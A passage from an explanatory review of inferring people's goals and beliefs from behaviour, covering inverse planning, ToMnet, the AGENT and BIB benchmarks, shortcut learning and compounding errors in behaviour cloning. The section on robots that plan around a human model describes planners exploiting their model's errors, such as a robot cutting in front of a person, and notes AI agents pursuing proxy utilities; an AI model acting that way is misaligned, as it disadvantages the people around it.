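| Overconfident, random errors | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner did better on average, but the network was not good at planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner reached 98.1 per cent of the maximum, while Shah and colleagues report about 87 and 86 per cent for the two learning methods. The exact planner also beat both methods on all five biased demonstrators that made no random errors, even though its assumption about those demonstrators was wrong.

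Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results support this only for demonstrators who made no random errors. When demonstrators did make random errors, the exact planner's score fell as low as 8.7 per cent, and its overall average was below that of either learning method. An exact planner that allowed for random errors might have done better, but they don't report one.

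Without the near-optimal start, joint training scored an average of only 2.6 per cent. Yet it predicted behaviour better. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it got 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's moves right, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. Its reward score was the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the reward it inferred hardly depended on the agent it was observing. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore also arises in practice, because a program that learns both the planner and the reward can predict behaviour well and still infer a useless reward.

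These experiments used small grids and simulated biases, and real people may well plan differently in different tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) replaces the explicit planner with an end-to-end learner that outputs a reward function. This learner can handle arbitrarily suboptimal behaviour, but it must be trained on demonstrations from people who behave the same way as the new ones, together with their true rewards. Real people's true rewards are about as hard to get as the belief labels ToMnet required.

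### Known goals, unknown beliefs

An observer may know exactly what an agent wants and still be unable to say what it will do somewhere new, because the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about that place. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much uncertainty this leaves. Their theorems are about AI agents and make these assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a world model, in which other variables and hidden chance factors determine the value of each variable.
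- It makes whichever decision has the highest expected utility under that model, and the observer can see the utility that results.
- The agent is "grounded": in the environment where the observer has watched it, its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40 per cent of patients are at level 1. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. Then another drug puts every patient at level 1. The AI has never seen the other 60 per cent of patients at that level, so its model may predict anything about them. It may believe that treatment 1 would work for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage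 points or worse by as much as 40, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose.

The general result says when an observer can rule a decision out. Let *q* be the share of past cases in which the new condition arose by itself, and let s₁ and s₀ be the success rates of the two treatments in those cases. If *q* is the same under both treatments and the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0 exactly when

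q s₁ − q s₀ − (1 − q) > 0

The last term is the share of cases in which the AI has never seen the condition, and all of them count against treatment 1. If *q* is 0.9 and the success rates are 1 and 0.5, the left side is 0.35, which rules out treatment 0. If *q* is 0.5 or less, the left side can't be positive whatever the success rates are, so in this simple case the new condition must already have occurred in more than half of the cases to rule out treatment 0.

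Watching the agent in several environments where it is grounded tightens the bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. Figures on the new patients help a little. If the AI knows that 90 per cent of an older population are at level 1, it could think treatment 1 worse for patients at that level by at most 0.55, which still doesn't rule out either treatment.

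The assumptions can be loosened, but the observer can then conclude less. In the original example, letting the AI's beliefs be slightly wrong changes the 0.4 to 0.55. If the AI is pursuing a proxy for the utility that the observer records, and nobody knows how the two are related, the observer can't infer anything from its behaviour about its choices in a new environment. Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour alone even in the familiar environment, such as whether an AI considers its decisions fair, in the sense that it would expect a person to get the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group.

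I think the negative result applies to anyone who acts on beliefs about cause and effect. Two people can behave identically in every familiar situation and differ in a new one. If the office kitchen closed, the woman with the mug might go upstairs or to the café next door, depending on beliefs that her usual walk never revealed. The guarantees are harder to apply to people. A developer can train an AI until it predicts the effects of its decisions well, and can record its utility, whereas people have false beliefs even about their own kitchens and nobody records their utility. An observer who has to allow for false beliefs, unrecorded utility and unknown biases can rule out less.

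### Choosing environments that reveal more

Some environments hide differences between agents, so an observer might learn more by choosing which environments to watch. Watching a variety of environments helps when the rationality model is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in environments whose actions have sufficiently different effects can guarantee that an inferred reward transfers to a new environment, even if the reward isn't fully identified.

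Interventions can reveal differences between users that observation alone does not. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) constructs a biased user in one environment and an unbiased user in another whose actions have identical probabilities, so an AI system cannot tell them apart however long it observes them. For confirmation bias, which depends on what the user already believes, a series of interventions with zero reward makes the two users distinguishable.

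In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) choose an environment by simulating agents with different planners in each candidate and calculating the expected information gain. This gain is the uncertainty about the planner before seeing any behaviour, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

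Their environments come from Mouselab-MDP, a task that psychologists use to study planning. The participant sees a tree of hidden rewards, pays to uncover some of them, then chooses a path from the root to the end of a branch. The simulated participants looked one, two or three steps ahead and could remember two or five uncovered values.

In the smallest tree, which had two levels and two branches at each fork, the expected information gain was zero. After ten rounds of behaviour, the posterior probability of each planning horizon was still one third. Testing thousands more participants on that tree would not have helped, but using larger trees did. When the program had to identify both horizon and memory, it was right 65 per cent of the time with three levels, 80 per cent with four and 88 per cent with five. Guessing would have been right 17 per cent of the time.

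No tree was best for every purpose. Smaller trees often gave more information per click, which matters when real participants get tired. Dubey and colleagues also report that, on the smallest tree, the program perfectly identified participants who looked one step ahead and remembered two values. They take this as a sign that small environments can reveal simple strategies, but it looks like an artefact. The program's overall accuracy on this tree was exactly one in six, so it must have given the same answer for all six types of participant and been right about only one.

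It is also unclear how much the calculation adds, because ranking the four trees by size would have given the same order. Dubey and colleagues do, however, expect such shortcuts to fail across a more varied set of environments.

In all of these trees, the researchers set the rewards and assumed that participants were trying to earn them. This let them learn about the planner, as the known rewards did for Shah and colleagues. Without that assumption, even the best-designed tree couldn't distinguish a participant who wants points from one who wants to lose them and always plans badly, because both would make the same clicks.

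## Failure in environments unlike the training ones

Researchers can choose where to watch people, but they can't foresee everywhere a finished system will have to work. A robot trained on recordings from a hundred kitchens will eventually enter one with a step in the middle of the floor. A situation is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The guarantees from learning theory don't extend to such situations, so a model's accuracy depends on what has changed and on what the model learned to rely on.

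### Four kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example | What an inverse planner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Familiar walls in a new arrangement | An up-to-date map |
| Physics or obstacles | A ramp, a bridge, a locked door | A simulator that covers the new object |
| Type of agent | Someone who wanders, or who sees only what is close by | A rationality model that fits the new agent |
| Mental state | A goal or false belief that no training agent had | A list of candidates that includes it |

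A new layout or obstacle is a covariate shift, in which the situations change but people respond to each one as they did before. A new type of agent responds differently to the same situation. One event can also be new in several ways. If somebody locks the kitchen door and tells only half the office, the locked door is a new obstacle, and the people who weren't told have a new false belief that it is unlocked.

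Inverse planners can also fail in new situations. They can handle a new layout, like the wall in the corridor, if their map shows it. They can handle other changes only if someone has already supplied the right simulator, rationality model or list of candidates.

### Shortcuts

Training reduces a network's errors on its training examples, but those errors can't show which of two rules is right if both give the same answer on every example. Suppose every recording comes from an office where the coffee machine stands by the window. A network could learn that people who want coffee walk to the machine, or that they walk to the window. Both rules fit every recording, and more recordings from the same office won't show which is right. The window rule is a shortcut, a rule that relies on a cue that tracks the mental state only in the training data.

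If someone moves the machine to the opposite wall, an inverse planner takes the new position as an input and recomputes the routes. The network also receives the new position, but its training never required it to use that input, so it may still infer that anyone walking to the window wants coffee.

A model can learn to rely on the cue even if it is sometimes wrong. If the machine stood by the window in 95 per cent of the recordings, switching to the correct rule could remove errors in only the other 5 per cent. If training tends to produce simple functions first, the model will often learn a simple shortcut before a more complicated rule that also works in other environments.

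As with the dots in the mazes, only cases where the two rules disagree can reveal a shortcut. Psychologists have long designed such cases for infants. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from 1998 in which babies aged five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys. The babies looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although reaching left was the more familiar movement. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the same toy rather than the same place.

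### AGENT: the same test for a network and a planner

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned experiments like this into a test for machines. Its short 3D animations show a sphere, cone or cube moving among walls, ramps, platforms, gaps, doors and bridges. Each trial starts with one or more familiarisation videos that show how an agent behaves. A test video then shows the same agent in a changed scene, or reveals something that a screen had hidden. The model rates how surprising the test video is.

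The test videos come in pairs, one expected and one surprising. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the surprising video the higher rating, so guessing scores .5. There are 1,920 training trials, 480 validation trials and 960 test trials, which form 480 pairs. The training trials contain only expected videos. The trials cover four scenarios:

- In *goal preferences*, an agent that chose one of two objects should choose it again, even if the objects have switched places.
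- In *action efficiency*, an agent that jumped over a wall to reach an object should go straight there once the wall has gone.
- In *unobserved constraints*, a screen hides the middle of an agent's detour. When the screen falls, it should reveal an obstacle that explains the detour.
- In *cost-reward trade-offs*, an agent crossed a medium obstacle for one object but only an easy one for another. When both objects are available, it should choose the one it worked harder for.

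Each scenario has two to five types of trial, for 13 types in all. Shu and colleagues showed a quarter of the test trials to 300 people. The average rating was higher for the surprising video in every pair, and a single person's ratings put 91% of the pairs in the right order.

The inverse planner, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, using cubes for the obstacles and spheres for everything else. It then plans the path that an agent with given rewards and movement costs would take. Its surprise rating is the average distance between such planned paths and the path in the video. It calibrates its estimates of the physics, rewards and costs on the training trials, and adjusts them for each agent using the familiarisation videos.

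ToMnet-G is a version of ToMnet that represents the agent, objects and obstacles as nodes in a graph. It summarises the familiarisation videos in a character embedding, predicts the agent's path in the new scene, and rates surprise by how far the actual path departs from the predicted one.

In the main results, both models received the true 3D position, size and colour of everything in the scene. Only BIPaCK had a physics engine and a planner.

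| Scenario | ToMnet-G, all types in training | ToMnet-G, one type held out | ToMnet-G, scenario held out | BIPaCK, all types in training | BIPaCK, one type held out | BIPaCK, scenario held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | .84 | .75 | .71 | .99 | .98 | .98 |
| Action efficiency | .98 | .66 | .65 | .97 | .97 | .95 |
| Unobserved constraints | .89 | .69 | .73 | .90 | .86 | .87 |
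| Cost-reward trade-offs | .89 | .48 | .75 | .95 | .94 | .92 |
| Overall | .90 | .65 | .71 | .96 | .94 | .94 |

When the training set included every type of trial, ToMnet-G did about as well as people and not much worse than the planner, BIPaCK. Its score fell by about a quarter on a type left out of training, while BIPaCK's hardly changed.

Surprisingly, ToMnet-G did better with a whole scenario missing from its training than with one type missing, because the training sets differed. To hold out one type, Shu and colleagues trained a separate network for each scenario on only that scenario's remaining types, whereas to hold out a scenario, they trained one network on the other three. The difference is largest for cost-reward trade-offs, a scenario with only two types. A network trained on one of these types scored .48 on the other, no better than guessing, while a network trained on the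 other three scenarios scored .75 without having seen either type.

### Two shortcuts in ToMnet-G

ToMnet-G also had trouble with some types it had trained on. In types 1.2 and 1.4 of the goal-preference scenario, the object the agent prefers is also easier to reach in the test video, and ToMnet-G scored 1.0 on both. In types 1.1 and 1.3, the two objects are equally hard to reach, so only the familiarisation video shows which one the agent will choose. ToMnet-G scored .57 and .67 on these. Shu and colleagues conclude that it was using obstacles as a cue instead of reasoning about costs and preferences.

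A program that always expected the agent to take the easier object, and guessed at random when neither was easier, would average .75 across the four types without using the familiarisation videos. ToMnet-G's score of .84 for the scenario is only .09 higher, which makes it much less impressive than it looks.

The most extreme score comes from type 2.5 in the action-efficiency scenario. In most other types in that scenario, the obstacle disappears, moves out of the way or gains a door, so the agent can take a straighter path than before. In type 2.5, the surprising video shows the agent passing through a solid wall. When this type was held out, ToMnet-G scored .05, meaning that in 95 per cent of the pairs it rated the walk through the wall as no more surprising than the sensible route.

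A score so far below .5 suggests that the model is consistently applying a wrong rule rather than guessing at random. Shu and colleagues included type 2.5 to detect models that ignore obstacles and predict whichever path is closest to a straight line. That rule works well on most of the other types but would get nearly every pair in type 2.5 wrong.

The pattern reversed when the researchers held the whole scenario out of training. ToMnet-G then scored .85 on type 2.5 but only .35 on type 2.1, in which the wall is gone and the agent should go straight. It may have learned from the other scenarios that agents make detours. In both cases, the network's predictions about walls seem to have depended on which paths were common in its training set.

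BIPaCK is less likely to make either mistake, because its physics engine doesn't let agents pass through walls and its planner doesn't route them around walls that aren't there. Its weakest results came from wrong estimates of how much effort an agent needs to jump.

### How much of this is due to planning?

BIPaCK differs from ToMnet-G in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of its advantage comes from planning and how much from physics. A network connected to the same physics engine might have learned not to predict walks through walls. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that BIPaCK needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene and a built-in model of its physics, which may not be available in the real world.

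ToMnet-G also trained on very little data, with 1,920 trials compared with up to 32 million examples for the original ToMnet. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on their dataset alone won't work, and they suggest that a network might generalise better after pre-training on a wider variety of physical scenes. AGENT is therefore good evidence that built-in knowledge helps when training data is scarce, but weaker evidence about what a network could learn from far more data.

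### Familiar skills in a new combination

Gandhi and colleagues gave their networks more training. Their benchmark, BIB, shows simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above, and includes 28,000 training episodes. In some, an agent moves to a single distant object. In others, it repeatedly chooses between two objects right beside it. The tests combine these tasks. An agent might choose between two distant objects, for example, so a model has to use what it learned about both preferences and navigation.

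The researchers trained three networks whose design borrows from ToMnet. One predicts the next frame of the video, and the other two predict the agent's next action. All three learned the training tasks but did badly on several of the tests. In each row of this table, guessing would score 50 per cent and a perfect model would score 100.

| Test | Action network without memory (%) | Action network with memory (%) | Video network with memory (%) |
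|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps its preference when the objects switch places | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Preference belongs to one agent, not to its replacement | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Agent takes a shorter path once a barrier has gone or moved | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Only an agent that was efficient before should be efficient now | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its goal | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

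On the preference test, the two networks with memory predicted in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. The network without memory scored well below chance because it had learned a different shortcut. During familiarisation, the preferred object always appears in roughly the same place, and this network predicted that the agent would return to that place, a mistake the babies avoided with the ball and the bear.

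The networks were very good at predicting efficient paths, but they also predicted efficient paths for agents that had just been taking pointless detours. Infants who watch such an agent don't seem to form any expectation about its next path.

Some of these failures may have more mundane causes. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the clips in the preference training were short because the objects were so close to the agent. The networks' memory may have failed to cope with the longer clips in the test. They also didn't test an inverse planner, because the existing one needed information that BIB doesn't provide, so the results don't show whether a planner would have done better than the three networks from 2021.

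### A new type of agent

Rabinowitz and colleagues used the random movers again to test ToMnet on unfamiliar agents. They trained a ToMnet on one species, then tested it on agents from another after a single observed move. Its predictions were worse than for the species it had trained on. They report the error as a divergence between predicted and true probabilities, not as a percentage of correct answers, but the exact Bayesian answers for these species show how bad the predictions can get.

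After seeing an agent make one move, an observer that has encountered only the most predictable species assigns a probability of 0.04 to the next move being different. If the agent belongs to the most random species, the next move will be different three-quarters of the time.

This observer applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its prior was wrong. A ToMnet that had learned the same prior perfectly would fail in the same way. A structured inverse planner has the same weakness if its rationality model describes a different type of agent from the one it is observing.

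Training on both species fixes this problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that a ToMnet trained on a mixture learned to work out which species it was observing. If the two are equally common, five identical moves in a row make the most predictable species about 100 times as likely as the most random one, so a few observations can be enough to tell them apart. But the mixture helps only with the species in it and similar ones.

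### Beliefs that the training data never showed

The best evidence that a network can generalise beyond its training data also comes from ToMnet. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained agents that could see only the squares around them, in mazes where the objects sometimes swapped places. If an agent didn't see the swap, it headed back to where it had last seen its preferred object. ToMnet's input included the whole maze, so it had to predict the behaviour of an agent with less information.

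ToMnet learned that a swap within an agent's view changes what the agent does next, while a swap out of view has much less effect. The pattern was the same even when its training data contained no swaps.

Without swaps, an object is always where the agent last saw it, so a network could also learn a shortcut here, predicting that agents head for wherever the object is now. That rule would fail after a swap the agent didn't see. ToMnet largely avoided this shortcut, possibly because the agents often didn't react to objects that ToMnet could see but they couldn't. The training data would then have included many examples of distant objects not affecting the next move, even though it had no examples of false beliefs.

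This result is limited because only the events were new to ToMnet. The agents were the same ones as in the version with swaps, and they had learned to expect occasional swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the two sets of curves "qualitatively identical" but don't quantify the similarity. Even when ToMnet had trained on swaps, it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect an agent.

### From beliefs to beliefs about beliefs

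In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small language models from scratch on more than a million short stories rather than trajectories. In each story, people leave a room one by one, and each may move an object to another container before leaving. The training questions were only about where one person thinks the object is. The test questions were nested, such as "Where does Oliver think Jack thinks the object is?"

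Across six levels of story complexity, the main model correctly answered 56 to 79 per cent of the questions about one person's belief about another's, and 46 to 69 per cent when the chain included a third person. Guessing among the three containers would be right 33 per cent of the time. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can generalise spontaneously from simple to nested beliefs.

Guessing is too low a baseline, though, because a model could often be right by ignoring Jack and answering the familiar question of where Oliver thinks the object is. If Oliver was still in the room when Jack left, Oliver knows where Jack thinks the object is, so the correct answer is Jack's belief. Otherwise, the correct answer is Oliver's own belief.

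If the questions pair people at random, this shortcut would score between 73 and 84 per cent, depending on the story's complexity. The model scored lower than that at five of the six levels of complexity and about the same at the sixth. Wang and Wang's largest model scored above 80 per cent, which is still about what the shortcut would score. Its accuracy on the questions where Oliver saw Jack leave would be much more informative, because ignoring Jack usually gives the wrong answer there.

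### More variety or more built-in structure?

If networks learn shortcuts, one remedy is to train them on so many situations that no shortcut works in all of them. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal et al., 2024) tested how well this works using competitive feeding, a task from animal psychology. A large treat and a smaller one are in separate boxes, and a player and a stronger opponent both want the large one. The opponent wins if both go for the same box, so the player has to work out which box the opponent will choose.

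The treats may swap boxes while a wall blocks the opponent's view. If the opponent knows where the large treat is, the player should take the small one. If the opponent has a false belief, the large treat may be available, but not always. For example, the opponent might see only the small treat go into a box, after which the treats swap unseen. The opponent will then go to that box, which now contains the large treat, so the player should still take the small one.

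Michelson and colleagues generated 47,040 trials and sorted them by whether the opponent was present and whether its belief about each treat was true, false or absent. Their network had no parts designed for theory of mind. It was right at least 97 per cent of the time on the kinds of trial it had trained on, even when these included every combination of beliefs. On new kinds of trial, it did well only if the best choice happened to follow the same policy as in training. Networks that trained on narrower subsets also had trouble generalising.

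High accuracy after training on every situation doesn't show that the network worked out what the opponent believed. Michelson and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on the full range of situations may memorise rules for each one. If so, varied training data helps mainly by leaving fewer situations that are new to the network. That is useful if designers can list the relevant situations in advance, which is much easier for a task with two treats and five boxes than for people in an office.

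The alternative is to build in some of the structure and learn the rest. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks*, start from a hand-written program that solves a similar game and replace its modules with neural networks. This shows which abilities a network can learn from a narrow range of experience and which are critical for generalisation. The comparison is cleaner than one between BIPaCK and ToMnet-G, because most of the system can stay the same while one part changes. They also compare ways for the learner to experience uncertainty, such as swapping roles with the opponent or hiding part of what the learner sees.

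Doering and colleagues structured their network so that it has to base its predictions on its own estimates of a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, plus the path so far. They trained it on 2,040 simulated walks by 15 pedestrians, who had one of eight patterns of belief about which places were open. The tests added pedestrians with new preferences and two new patterns of false belief. All the walks took place on the same map, so the study tests new agents and mental states but not new layouts or obstacles.

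The table shows how often each method picked the right destination from 24 when given half of the path. The inverse planner had the map and used the pedestrian's earlier destinations as its prior.

| Test | Structured network (%) | Inverse planner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pedestrians, familiar belief patterns | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| New pedestrians, familiar belief patterns | 36.1 | 40.4 |
| Familiar pedestrians, new belief patterns | 34.4 | 34.0 |
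| New pedestrians, new belief patterns | 38.0 | 39.8 |

Neither kind of novelty hurt the structured network's performance much. A similar network received the same training labels but didn't have to base its prediction on the estimated preferences and beliefs. It scored only 28.5 per cent for familiar pedestrians with new belief patterns and 28.8 per cent for new pedestrians. The built-in structure therefore seems to help.

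It is less clear whether inferring beliefs helps. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief part of the network, its accuracy with familiar belief patterns changed by less than one percentage point, while removing the preference part reduced accuracy substantially. The belief estimates were also poor, with an F1 score of 33 per cent for the places that a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed (F1 combines the share of these places that the network found with the share of its guesses that were right). No pedestrian thought that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so a network could often predict the destination without knowing about false beliefs.

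In a harder test, the researchers edited the network's estimate of a simulated pedestrian's belief or preference halfway through a walk and recorded the destination it now predicted. They then gave the pedestrian the same new belief or preference and observed where it went. When pedestrians had many false beliefs, the network predicted the right destination 18 to 22 per cent of the time after a change of preference, but only 6 to 8 per cent after a change of belief.

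## Situations that exist only because the AI acts

A robot can also create new situations itself. Suppose the woman with the mug shares the office kitchen with a delivery robot, and she steps aside whenever it comes within a metre of her. The engineers recorded her for a month with the robot parked in a corner, so none of the recordings shows her stepping aside. Once the robot starts work and drives towards the coffee machine, it has to predict something its training data doesn't contain. This is a covariate shift that the robot causes by moving. (She may also come to respond differently once she is used to the robot, which is a separate problem.)

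### Why planners find the gaps in a human model

A human model here is whatever the robot uses to predict a person's next actions, whether an end-to-end learner or a structured planner. The robot estimates how each of its possible plans would turn out if the person did what the model predicts, then picks the plan with the best estimate. This favours plans whose estimates are too high, and the estimates are least reliable for plans that appear in no recording.

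Suppose that waiting for the woman to finish at the machine would delay the robot by four seconds, and the model estimates this correctly. The robot could instead cut in front of her in 20 slightly different ways. Each would delay it by six seconds, because she would stop and hesitate. The model has no recordings of anybody cutting in, so its 20 estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of two seconds. The lowest estimate will be about 2.3 seconds on average, so the robot will nearly always cut in and lose two seconds compared with waiting. If the planner considers 200 ways of cutting in, the lowest estimate will average about half a second, which is even further from the true delay of six seconds.

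In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) expect the same of reinforcement learning, in which an agent finds a good policy by trial and error. If the agent practises with a model that imitates people, it will exploit the model's mistakes in unfamiliar states.

The model can also underrate an unfamiliar plan. This error is harder to correct than overrating one, which a robot that keeps learning will discover when it tries the plan. The robot won't try a plan it underrates, so it collects no evidence that the plan is good.

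### How small errors compound

Most plans take more than one step, so the robot has to feed the model's predictions back into the model. It predicts the person's first move, works out the resulting state, and predicts her next move from there. If the first prediction is wrong, the second may start from a state that never occurred in the data.

The simplest end-to-end human model is a behaviour clone, a network trained to output the action that the recorded person took in each state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the errors of such a clone can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in this form:

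J(clone) ≤ J(person) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the person, averaged over the states the person visits.

At each of the T steps, the clone has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that mistake it may be in states with no recordings, where nothing limits its errors, so it may get all the remaining steps wrong, and there are at most T of these. The bound on the expected number of mistakes is therefore T × ε × T, or T²ε. With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, the bound is 100, the total number of steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected number would be Tε, or 1.

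Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do reach this bound. For example, a clone that always gets the first step wrong but matches the person in every state she visits after that has an average error rate of 1 per cent. If the first mistake ruins every later step, all 100 are wrong. Errors that are spread evenly do less damage. A clone with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step until its first mistake completes all 100 steps correctly 37 per cent of the time. Even if its first mistake ruined every later step, it would get only about 37 steps wrong on average. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for a bad case from sequence prediction, where a model trained on correct previous outputs has to use its own instead. For the same ε and T, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, which is still far more than 1.

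A robot's model of a person can also fail in a way the theorem doesn't cover. The error rate ε applies to states the person visited while the engineers were recording her. If the robot's first move puts her in a situation unlike any of these, a low ε doesn't limit the error of even the model's first prediction.

### When errors compound less, and when they compound more

Errors do less harm when the expert can recover from them. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound on the extra cost, uTε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs three steps to get back on course, *u* is about 3 and the bound in the example is 3 instead of 100. But this bound uses the clone's error rate in the states that the clone itself visits, which can't be measured from recordings of the person alone.

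A clone's errors also compound less if it can represent the person's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) finds that behaviour cloning's error grows strongly with the horizon in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with learners that could represent the expert's policy, had found little growth. The paper concludes that misspecification, where the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, may be a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of data. Any clone of a real person is probably misspecified to some extent, because the person acts on thoughts and memories that the recordings leave out.

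*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that methods which learn each step only from recordings up to that step can't in general keep their error from growing in proportion to the horizon, H. When the expert's choices are partly random, the statistical part of this lower limit on error is proportional to H/√*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded trajectories, so four times as many recordings halve it.

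The problem is worse for continuous actions. The T²ε bound counts each action as either right or wrong, and a clone never matches a steering angle exactly, so every action counts as wrong and the bound is useless. Researchers instead measure how far the clone's actions are from the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in control systems that look harmless. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this. But if the expert's recorded behaviour is varied enough, plain cloning avoids the problem.

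Memory can also help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that error can grow as fast as 2^H over a horizon of H steps when a policy uses only the current state. Predicting blocks of *k* actions at a time can reduce this to the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For a horizon of 20 and blocks of five, ignoring constants, this lowers the figure from about a million to about 1,300. Policies that predict each action from an earlier state get the same reduction, so the benefit seems to come from using past states rather than from the blocks. A model of a person might also benefit from a record of what that person was doing a few steps earlier.

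These results all concern a clone trained to copy the expert. A robot that plans around a person may choose an action that nobody in the recordings took.

### A merge that works only if the other driver reacts

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) built a driving task of this kind in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction). A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a simulated human driver is coming up from behind in the middle or left lane. The robot loses time if it lets the driver pass before moving left. It does better by merging in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room.

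The simulated driver repeatedly plans five steps ahead. Its objectives are to make progress, stay in the centre of its lane and on the road, drive smoothly and keep away from other cars. It also has access to the robot's plan.

One version of the robot used a theory of mind, a structured model in which the driver maximises a weighted sum of exactly these preferences. The robot had to infer only the weights from recorded driving. Another version used a "black box", a neural network that predicts what the driver will do from the state of the road, both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. The researchers first trained both on recordings of the driver alone on the road, then tried several sources of further data.

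| Robot's human model | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Recordings of the driver near a car at constant speed | Merged in front, and did so faster with more data |
| Black box | The same recordings | Let the driver pass, with no improvement |
| Black box | The robot's own encounters, with repeated retraining | Let the driver pass, with no improvement |
| Black box | Its own encounters plus those of an ideal robot | Caught up in reward, with about ten times the data |
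| None (reinforcement learning) | Trial and error on the road | Far lower reward, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The theory-of-mind model was already ahead of the black box before it received any of the further data. Both had trained on a driver who was alone, so nothing the robot did could affect the driver. The black box therefore learned predictions that hardly changed with the robot's plan, and the planner treated the driver as something it couldn't influence. The theory-of-mind model ended up with some weight on keeping away from other cars, which let the planner predict that the driver would slow down if a car merged in front.

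The black-box network still failed when its training data included recordings with a second car. A car passing at a constant speed affects the driver only mildly, and the network couldn't extrapolate from that to the strong effect of a merge.

The robot's own encounters didn't help either, which is more surprising. The black box didn't predict that the driver would make room, so the robot never merged in front, and its new data contained only drivers going past. Even if the black box had predicted all of these encounters perfectly, the robot would still have waited, because merging was the kind of underrated plan that a robot never tests.

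Data from a robot that planned with the true model of the driver broke the cycle. Swamy and colleagues call this idealised exploration, which they admit is a form of cheating, since anybody who had the true model wouldn't need to learn one. It may also have worked less well than the reward suggests. They write that the black box reached the structured model's performance, but that on average it still waited for the driver to pass before merging.

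The comparison favors the structured theory-of-mind model in one respect, because its list of preferences exactly matched the driver's. The researchers note that if the model had started with different weights, and its recordings had not shown cars influencing each other, it would have failed just as the black box did. Even its own encounters might not have corrected it.

### Deliberately wrong theories of mind

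The researchers next changed the driver and left the robot's theory as it was. They made eight altered drivers:

- one with blind spots, and one that dislikes having a car in its blind spot;
- one that swerves away as soon as the robot angles towards its lane;
- one that plans a single step ahead;
- one that is more sensitive to cars in front and behind than to cars at its side;
- one that can turn and accelerate only half as hard;
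- a panicky one that drives slowly and stops dead if another car is close behind;
- an aggressive one that wants to stay in front of the robot.

The black box received data from idealised exploration wherever possible. After retraining on each altered driver, the structured model still did better at first. The black box caught up in most cases but never overtook it.

Swamy and colleagues trace much of this apparent evidence for structure to an accident. With the aggressive driver, the theory of mind wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. This was a mistake over the planner's horizon, the short period it could plan ahead, but it earned more reward over the whole drive because the robot got past the trucks sooner. The wrong prediction happened to compensate for the short horizon. In another task, the two might just as easily make each other worse.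 The researchers expect black-box models to perform better in general, given enough of the right data.

In a transfer test, the robot met the altered drivers using a model trained only on the original one. The theory of mind tended to do better here too. It earned even more reward than before with the three drivers that were slower than the original, because they were easier to merge in front of. The black box predicted these drivers poorly and did badly. Both models kept their original performance with the driver that swerves early and the one that guards its blind spot.

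The score is again how well the robot drove, and some altered drivers made its preferred manoeuvre easier. The test shows that the robot's plans transferred, but it is weaker evidence that its beliefs about the driver did.

### The two versions of the driving study

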